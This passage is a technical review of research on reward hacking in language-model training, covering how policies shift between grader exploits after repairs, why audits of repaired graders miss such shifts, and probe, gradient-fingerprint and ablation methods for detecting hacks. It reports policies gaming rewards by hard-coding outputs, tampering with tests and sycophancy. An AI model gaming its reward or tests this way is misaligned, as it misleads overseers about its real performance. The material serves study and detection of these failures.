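Both policies end up exploiting B, so we can't tell from the result of retraining whether a policy was exploiting it before. That result is evidence of earlier use only to the extent that it is more likely if the policy had already been using B. When B is the only known flaw still open, a policy under strong pressure to raise its reward will probably find it either way.

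The experiments by Beigi and colleagues show how large the mistake could be. All three branches began as copies of one policy, which hacked in 40% of its outputs. No exploit can have appeared in more than 40% of those outputs, yet each rose to between 49% and 61% when it was the only one left open. Someone who saw only the `conftest.py` branch might conclude that most of the original hacking had used `conftest.py`. Each of the other two branches would suggest the same about its own exploit, but at most one of these conclusions can be right if each hack used a single exploit. Beigi and colleagues do not report how common each exploit was at step 180, so we cannot tell from the branches how the original hacking was divided among the three.

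The inference is plainly false for the policy of Lamparth and colleagues, whose confident wording increased only after they penalised length.

The policy may move from A to B for several other reasons. It may already have exploited B at a low rate, and done so more often only once A stopped crowding B out. Practice on A may have made it readier to use B. Exploiting A may have prevented it from exploiting B until the repair. Or it may have been about to move to B even without the repair, which a control run with the original grader would show.

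The investigator needs outputs saved before the repair to find out whether the policy was already exploiting B. Re-scoring those outputs with only B open gives excess rewards of 2 and 20 percentage points for the two imaginary policies. If B raises the reward only in combination with another flaw, the investigator also has to re-score them with both flaws open.

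## Why a repaired grader can pass its audit while exploitation moves

Retraining a policy is expensive, so developers often audit a repaired grader instead, using it to score a fixed set of answers and looking for signs of the old flaw. Lamparth and colleagues call the prompts and answers in such a check the audit distribution. These might be other models' answers, or pairs that people have ranked. The policy-induced distribution consists of the answers a particular policy gives to its prompts. Training with the repaired grader changes the policy's answers but not the audit set, so the audit can't detect when the policy starts exploiting a different flaw. Beigi and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they closed two of three coding exploits.

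### How a correction passes its own audit

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. A common repair estimates how strongly the score depends on length and subtracts that amount. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general case with a list of features φ₁, …, φ_K, each of them a number such as an answer's length or its degree of confidence. The linear reliance of a score R on these features is the set of coefficients g₁, …, g_K for which

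g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K

comes closest to R over the audit answers, by least squares. In matrix form,

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where Φ is the column of features and E is the average over the audit distribution. To remove feature i, the developer subtracts its share:

corrected R = R − g_iφ_i.

This step is called a projection. If the developer fits the same regression to the corrected score, the coefficient of feature i is exactly zero and the other coefficients are unchanged. The corrected grader will therefore always pass an audit that tests for leftover reliance on length in the same answers, whatever the correction does to other answers.

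Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for every 100 words up to 500 words, but no more after that. All the audit answers are shorter than 500 words, so the developer subtracts 2 points per 100 words, and the audit then shows no effect of length on the score. But a policy that writes 900-word answers receives a bonus of 10 points and a deduction of 18, so the corrected grader undervalues its answers by 8 points. Real reward models may behave similarly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that the effect of length on reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

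The size of the correction also depends on the audit set. If the set had included enough 900-word answers, the developer would have subtracted less. So the same repair method can help or harm a policy, depending on which audit set the developer uses to fit the correction.

### What a repair can do to the policy

Lamparth and colleagues assess a repair by comparing two policies that start from the same model, one trained with the original grader and the other with the repaired one. They measure the change in true reward, which is the quality the designers want and which a clean score is meant to measure. They also check for changes in spurious features other than the one the repair targets. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the average true reward once the other features are fixed.

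| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for genuine success because the answers do improve. If a repair has no effect, the policy may hardly have been exploiting the repaired flaw.

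Overcorrection may occur because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer. Lamparth and colleagues suggest telling these causes apart by training with only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful.

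This scheme counts any shift in another spurious feature, including a decrease. A policy whose outputs become shorter and less confident would therefore go in the right-hand column, although most people wouldn't say it had substituted one exploit for another.

### Four policies with the same audit

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no audit of this kind can reliably tell the outcomes apart. Their proof uses a standard model of training, in which the policy earns its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one it started from. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability

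π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β).

Training makes well-scored answers more likely, in proportion to how often the reference policy already gave them. If the reference policy's long answers tend to be confident, a reward for length will also make the trained policy more confident.

The theorem states that the same repair can lead to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, depending on the reference policy. The audit set, the grader, the true reward and everything an auditor could measure are the same in all four cases. The result holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit answer.

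In the construction, each answer has three features, called length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone. The grader adds all three, and the repair removes length. In the audit set, the three features are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reference policies have the same means and variances but differ in how length correlates with the other two features.

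Removing the reward for length changes the trained policy's average on each feature by minus that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. With β = 1, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
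| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be worse, so rewarding length lowered quality and removing that reward raises it. In the last row, longer answers tend to be better, so the same repair lowers quality.

In the third row, confidence falls, so the policy has moved away from both spurious features. The scheme calls this substitution only because its definition counts falls. The result doesn't depend on counting falls, however. If length had a correlation of −0.5 with confidence instead, confidence would rise by 0.5, quality would still fall by 0.1, and the audit would be the same.

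The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often it does. Audits still carry some information about the resulting policies. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label error. Reward models that scored higher on a standard benchmark generally produced better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model only selected the best of several answers, and 0.61 when the policy trained against it.

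However, an auditor can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each audit answer by exp(R/β), if the answers come from the reference policy and β is known. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives, which is also where the reweighting in the Wordle experiment failed.

### Why a grader-only test cannot identify the exploit

The same gap affects diagnosis even without a repair. Suppose an audit finds all three flaws in the customer-support judge, and two policies are trained against that judge. One writes long, hesitant answers without references and gains 10 points, all through L. The other writes short, confident answers with invented references and gains 22 points through C and K. The audit result is the same for both policies because it depends only on the judge and the audit answers.

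Adding audit answers or testing for more features produces a better list of the judge's flaws, but only re-scoring the policy's own answers can show which of those flaws the policy exploits.

### What to measure after a repair

Lamparth and colleagues pair the impossibility theorem with a sufficiency theorem. If the developer knows the change in true reward and the change in the average of every other spurious feature, both measured on the policies' own answers, the developer can always assign the correct outcome. The proof is short because these are the quantities that define the outcomes. The theorem's practical value is as a list of what to collect:

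- answers from a policy optimised with the original grader and from one optimised with the repaired grader, both from the same reference policy
- a measure of true reward that doesn't share the grader's flaws
- the average of each spurious feature in both sets of answers

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy as spurious features. The developer can produce the answers with a short training run or with best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to each prompt and keeps the one the grader scores highest. They also recommend repeating the test with a second reference policy from a different model family, since the choice of reference policy alone can change the outcome.

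A repair can also change how far apart the scores are. The training formula depends only on the ratio of the score R to β, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. An audit of whether the grader ranks answers correctly can't detect this, because halving the scores doesn't change their order. Developers should therefore report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair.

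Measurements are noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues count a shift only if it exceeds its margin of error. A small study has wide margins, which make it more likely to find no substitution. Tracking many features makes false positives more likely. With ten features and 95% intervals, the chance that at least one appears to shift by luck is about 40% if the errors are independent.

The largest limitation is that the audit can detect changes only in the features it measures. A developer who tracks only length and confidence could certify a repair to the customer-support judge while the policy fills its answers with invented references. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and say that even a thorough test supports only a claim of "no substitution within the measured panel". Averages can also hide a change, for example if half the answers become more confident and the other half less.

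### A length penalty in training

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO for 600 steps. The grader was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds, for twelve runs. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and asked them for the probability that each answer was right. They also tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

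| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But from λ = 0 to λ = 8, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true reward. They found no significant change in sycophancy, which they measured by how often the policy changed its answer when a user questioned it.

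The penalty clearly caused the harm, since training without it left confidence and accuracy unchanged, but how it did so is less certain. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 at λ = 0 and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounts for 0.04.

The experiment also did not show that the policy earned more reward by being confident. Lamparth and colleagues infer this from other studies, in which reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. But expressions of doubt make answers longer, so a policy under pressure to be brief might drop them even if confidence did not affect the reward. An investigator could check whether it did by re-scoring the saved training answers with the preference for confidence in place and then with it removed.

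The strongest penalty, λ = 8, also overcorrected for length. Ordinary training had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, but this penalty cut the average to 22 tokens below its starting point. With λ = 4, length returned to about its starting point, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy (0.47 to 0.57) included the original 0.56. Part of the damage at λ = 8 may therefore come from an excessive penalty. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and testing more values of λ would help separate the explanations.

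A similar length penalty had a different side effect in work that Lamparth and colleagues describe. Miao and colleagues (2025) used three other models and a different reward model, and late in training the policies began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. However, Miao and colleagues showed this only with examples and did not compare it with training without the penalty.

### What simple corrections achieve

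Some flaws do respond well to a simple repair. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a correction that removes a direction from the reward model's activations before the model computes its score, as Beigi and colleagues removed one from their policy's activations. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues found the direction by comparing wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers to maths problems.

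Fein and colleagues found that the oldest of their five reward models preferred wordy answers, while several newer ones sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. They suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length. The activation correction reduced both kinds of error. On a general benchmark, it also cut the oldest model's rank correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067.

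The same method reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models. Before the correction, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a remark such as "I'm not entirely sure". The method also significantly reduced a preference for answers in particular positions in a list in three models.

Applying all three repairs reduced general accuracy only slightly, lowering the average benchmark score from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues consider a loss of less than five points acceptable. That threshold is generous, since only about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard, but the loss they measured was 0.8 points.

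The right amount of the direction to remove varied between models. In a separate test of whether reward models prefer high stated confidence only for correct answers, removing the full direction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another. Removing half of the direction did no harm in the second model.

Two other biases persisted. To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. The models' scores also correlated with how typical an answer's style was of particular language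 models. The correlation was weak on average (about 0.1), but for some it was 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Fein and colleagues expect a simple correction to fail here too, because style is mixed up with content.

### Testing two corrections on selected answers

Lamparth and colleagues ran a harder test of this correction and an older one. The older method, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt, selected the one that each of the five reward models scored highest, and compared the selections before and after correction.

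The curve method succeeded by its own standard, cutting the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. But that measure pools answers to different prompts, and when a reward model is used to choose between answers, they are all answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

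In this table, the win rate is how often a judge preferred the answer chosen after correction, adjusted for length. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After curve | After activation correction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, activation correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
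| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

A better audit would have caught some of this by calculating the within-prompt correlation from saved answers. But that correlation didn't predict the outcome either. The activation correction brought the AllenAI model's correlation close to zero, and its choices then had the lowest win rate in the table. The curve left the smallest Skywork model with the strongest correlation, yet its choices improved slightly. Lamparth and colleagues did not track other features in this test, so the test can't distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

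The test used one fixed strength for every model, so it may also understate how well the curve method works. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, policies trained on the corrected rewards gained about 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate.

The activation correction did better overall, improving the choices of four of the five models. It also raised average accuracy on maths problems from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from the older DeBERTa model. Lamparth, Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both papers, which report the same figures for this test, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Neither paper trained a policy against a reward model with the activation correction.

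### What published repairs report

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. None had reported enough to establish success by their standard.

| Evidence about the resulting policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but other features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No usable measure of the change in true reward | 13 |

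For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of harm comes from the best-of-64 test, not the original papers. The other 25 repairs may well have succeeded. A few works tracked something besides quality, usually length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also tracked refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points under best-of-N selection. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the resulting policy's answers.

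## Evidence from inside the policy and the reward model

Two exploits can look alike even when a developer tracks the right behaviours after a repair. A long, flattering answer may earn its score through its length, its flattery or both, and a developer can't tell which from the text. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of exploitation in activations. The reward model's activations may show what it responds to, and the policy's may show how it produces the behaviour.

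A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a property of a text, such as whether it is a hack. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. An ablation tests whether the network uses a component or direction by removing it and measuring what changes. Beigi and colleagues, for example, removed three directions from their coding policy. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept.

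*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the concept an investigator wants may be missing from the features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a feature's direction can match the concept's even if the feature never becomes active when the concept is present. An investigator therefore has to confirm a plausible label by intervening on the feature.

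### One detector for several exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's activations just before they become a score, and estimates the probability A that a response deserves its reward. The Hacker is a policy whose own training reward is

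reward model's score + λ log A,

minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It therefore gains most from exploits that the Auditor misses. The reward model stays fixed throughout.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, and a high score alone doesn't prove that a response is one. Beigi and colleagues select Hacker responses with a high value of

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the number of points by which the response outscores the answer people preferred, divided by the number by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the response, in activation space, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by 2 points and the response outscores the preferred answer by 3, G is 1.5. With a C of 0.2, S is 1.2.

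The experiments covered sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, in which a program hard-codes the expected outputs or tampers with the tests. On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. GPT-4, judging the text alone, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. The activations therefore contain information about exploitation that is missing from the score. However, the Auditor's genuine training examples came from a preference dataset and its exploits from the Hacker, so it may do well partly by recognising the source of a response.

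A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response, so 0.5 is chance. The Auditor averaged 0.82 on the type of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, reached 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

The strong transfer between sycophancy and length could mean that the reward model overrates both for the same internal reason, so one repair might fix both. Alternatively, the Auditor could be too coarse to tell them apart. Flattery makes answers longer, as Keough suggested about the Gemini responses, so a detector that mainly responds to length would catch many sycophantic answers. Testing the length-trained Auditor on short flattering answers would help distinguish these explanations, because length couldn't explain why it flagged them.

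Under either reading, the Auditor produces a single probability and doesn't identify a flaw, even when Beigi and colleagues use it to train a policy by multiplying each reward by a power of A. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average answer from 347 tokens to 178, almost as far as the 162 tokens reached with an Auditor trained on length. Suppressing both exploits together helps with prevention, but it doesn't help determine how much of the reward came from each.

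The Hacker's exploits also spread from one task to another, but in a different pattern. Training it only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy earned no reward. Training it only on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. These results are compatible with the detectors' poor transfer, because the detectors use the reward model's activations, not the policy's. A policy could acquire a general tendency to exploit graders even if the reward model represents flattery and rigged programs quite differently. Both increases are measured against the model before training, though, so part of each could be a side effect of reinforcement learning in general.

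The rise in sycophancy could lead to a wrong attribution, because a sycophancy detector would flag many of the code-trained Hacker's answers even though sycophancy explains none of the reward it gained in training.

### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

*IR³* doesn't need access to the reward model. It uses samples from the policy before and after training, and produces a list of features instead of a single probability. Solving the training formula given earlier for the reward R gives

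R(x, y) = β log[π_trained(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

An answer that training made much more likely must therefore have earned a high reward. The method trains a network to distinguish the trained policy's answer from four answers by the starting policy. The network's score for an answer is the reconstructed reward. For five known reward models, the rank correlation between real and reconstructed rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

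A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from features. Flagging the features behind known hacks takes about 100 to 500 labelled examples per kind of hack. For a policy that had learned to write long answers, this method flagged 22 features in four families: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. These families are more informative than a word count, and each suggests a grader repair to test.

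In theory, the reconstruction can also separate a rewarded behaviour from an unrewarded one that tends to occur with it. Suppose a judge rewards only confident wording, and confident answers tend to be long. Training will make long answers more common, but it won't make long, hesitant answers more likely relative to short, hesitant ones, so the formula assigns no reward to length. The network needs samples in which length and confidence vary separately to learn this. If nearly every answer is either long and confident or short and hesitant, it can't separate the effects of length and confidence.

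*IR³* doesn't test combinations of flaws. Its three kinds of hacking come from separate runs, in which the policies exploited a synthetic reward, a preference for length and a preference for cautious refusals. Its list of feature contributions also couldn't reveal an interaction between two features, because the reconstructed reward is a sum. Deleting two features always lowers that reward by the sum of their contributions, whatever the real grader would do.

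For the customer-support judge, the list might contain one feature for an air of thoroughness, worth 10 points, and another for an air of authority, worth 12. The list would be correct, but it wouldn't show that either length or confident wording alone is enough to earn the 10 points, so an investigator would still have to re-score the answers with the real judge.

Retraining the policy that refused too often on a reward that penalised all of its flagged features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. This is evidence that the features contributed as a group, but finding out which ones were responsible would take further runs that penalise them separately and in combination.

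### Gradient fingerprints

A gradient records how a network's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use gradients to find hacks whose written reasoning looks sound:

1. Add small trainable adapters to five of the policy's layers and compute the gradient of each response with respect to them.
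2. Compress each gradient into 1,024 numbers, the response's fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Ask a strong language model to inspect the 16 responses nearest each cluster's centre, and label the cluster with fewer genuine solutions as hacking.

In the mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt leaked the answer in a disguised form, such as a problem ID. In the logic task, the policy could guess among a few multiple-choice options. The method's F1 score was around 80% on the coding and logic tasks, compared with about 60% for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flagged responses that are hacks. On the mathematics task, performance dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size.

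The fingerprints separate hacks from genuine solutions but do not identify which flaw a hack exploits, and each set of tasks contains only one loophole. The cluster labels can also make a cluster look purer than it is. In the coding runs, the language model classed 94% to 100% of the cleaner cluster as genuine, but a counterfactual test confirmed only 55% to 59%. The test replaces the leaked answer with a wrong one and counts a success as a hack if the policy then fails. Unlike the fingerprints, it identifies the flaw, because it changes only the leak.

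Fingerprints may still distinguish one exploit from another. On the logic task, they formed roughly two groups at step 10, and a third had appeared by step 25. The third group could reflect a second exploit or a difference in style or question type. Researchers could check by training on one set of problems with two loopholes, each open on a random half of the problems, and seeing whether the groups match the loopholes.

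### Masking inside the network

Ablating a feature that a detector links to hacking may not stop the hacking even if the feature contributes to it, because in a network, as in a grader, other parts can make up for the one removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less.

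In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If removing a layer should have lowered the score by 10 points, it would instead lower it by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

Either the grader or the network can mask the effect of ablating an exploit. Suppose an investigator ablates the direction for long answers in the customer-support policy, and the reward doesn't change. If the answers have become shorter, the grader is masking the effect, because confident wording still earns the 10 points. If they are as long as before, another part of the network may have taken over, or the investigator may have ablated the wrong direction. The reward alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the investigator should also measure answer length.

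### How much an ablation removes

This effect is usually called self-repair, which suggests that other components respond to the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the compensating components were already counteracting the ablated one and its removal exposes their opposition.

They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. For each pair, the researchers varied the activation of these core neurons on a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is the midpoint. Between +1 and −1, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict followed roughly a straight line:

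contribution = a + γλ.

A hypothetical component with a = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 at the normal value, +1 at the midpoint and +4 at the opposite value. Someone who compared only the −2 and the +4 might think the component had switched on to repair the damage, but the same rule produced both. Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in this example.

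Common ablations do not control λ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 4 removes the signal that separates them. Setting it to zero, a standard method, gives a λ of −4 on the true statement, far beyond the value for the false statement. Setting it to a dataset average of 4.5 leaves half the signal. Two investigators who ablate the same exploit feature could therefore report different effects if they chose different replacement values.

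For a feature linked to confident wording, an investigator could measure its value in a confident and a hesitant answer to the same prompt, then test several values in between. If another suspect behaviour increases when the feature is ablated, the feature may have been suppressing it. The policy can't have learned a new exploit in response to the ablation, because it has had no further training.

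Ablating one feature at a time can also miss joint effects. In models with two core neurons, changing both shifted more of the later components than changing either alone, and at small doses the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one true-or-false task with single-token answers, so the straight-line rule may not hold for a policy that writes long responses or programs.

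### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite answers about a component even if no component compensates for another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network whose components add their contributions to a score. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on two inputs, whereas ablation removes only its contribution on the current input, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

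Khemais's construction is easy to adapt to a hacking policy. Suppose the policy answers honestly when the score is positive and hacks when it is negative.

| Contribution to the score | Honest run | Hacking run |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three components | +1 | −0.5 |
| Rest of the network | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | −1 |

Patching any one component from the honest run into the hacking run raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and the policy answers honestly. Ablating any one component in the hacking run raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the policy still hacks. Each component would therefore look decisive from the patching results but unimportant from the single-ablation results. Ablating all three raises the score to 0.5 and stops the hacking.

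Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values under two query formats. Patching one component changed the answer in 85% of test pairs, but with the weights behind that component ablated, the network still answered 57% of the relevant queries correctly.

Removing more components can reverse an effect. In another of these networks, ablating one attention head caused one mistake on 93% of queries in the first format and barely affected the second. Also ablating the other main block in the same layer restored performance on the first format and caused the opposite mistake on 98% of queries in the second. An investigator who removes exploit features cumulatively could see a similar reversal and attribute the effect to the wrong feature.

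A disagreement between patching and ablation doesn't prove that components are redundant. If a component contributes 2 points to the honest run and nothing to the hacking run, patching it adds 2 points and ablating it does nothing, even if no other component does the same job. As with noising and denoising, an investigator has to test components together to establish redundancy. The theory's predictions also matched the edited networks less well as interactions between components grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 sets of ablations.

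### Testing internal methods on known combinations

Internal methods can help most before re-scoring. The features from *IR³* can add candidates to the investigator's list of flaws, such as restatement or needless caveats. Fingerprints can identify suspicious responses whose reasoning looks sound, and the investigator can then re-score those responses with the suspected flaw fixed.

Researchers have not yet shown that internal methods can identify several flaws behind the same response. The nearest case is a Hacker that Beigi and colleagues trained on sycophancy, length and code gaming together. It reached exploit rates of 68.9%, 78.1% and 59.7% respectively, but these separate rates don't show which exploits raised the reward of any particular response.

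Researchers could build a better test by adding the customer-support judge's two overlapping bonuses, 10 points for thoroughness and 12 for authority, to the CHERRL test bed. They should also include a behaviour that often accompanies the rewarded ones but doesn't affect the score, such as a stock closing phrase.

They would then know in advance what should happen when an ablation suppresses particular behaviours in long, confident answers with unchecked citations:

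| Behaviour suppressed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Length | 0 |
| Confident wording | 12 |
| Unchecked citations | 12 |
| Length and confident wording | 22 |
| Length and unchecked citations | 12 |
| Confident wording and unchecked citations | 12 |

If ablating the length feature lowered the reward, the ablation must have changed something besides length, perhaps by making the answers less confident. If ablating the features for length and confident wording together lowered the reward by only 12 points, the ablation probably failed to shorten the answers.

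Detectors need a different check. Researchers could train a detector on runs with a single planted flaw, then test it on new runs with several flaws and different random seeds. It should identify length, confident wording and citations as behaviours that can earn reward, but not the closing phrase. If it also flags the closing phrase, it is detecting whatever became more common in training, which researchers could find with far less work by counting behaviours in the policy's outputs.
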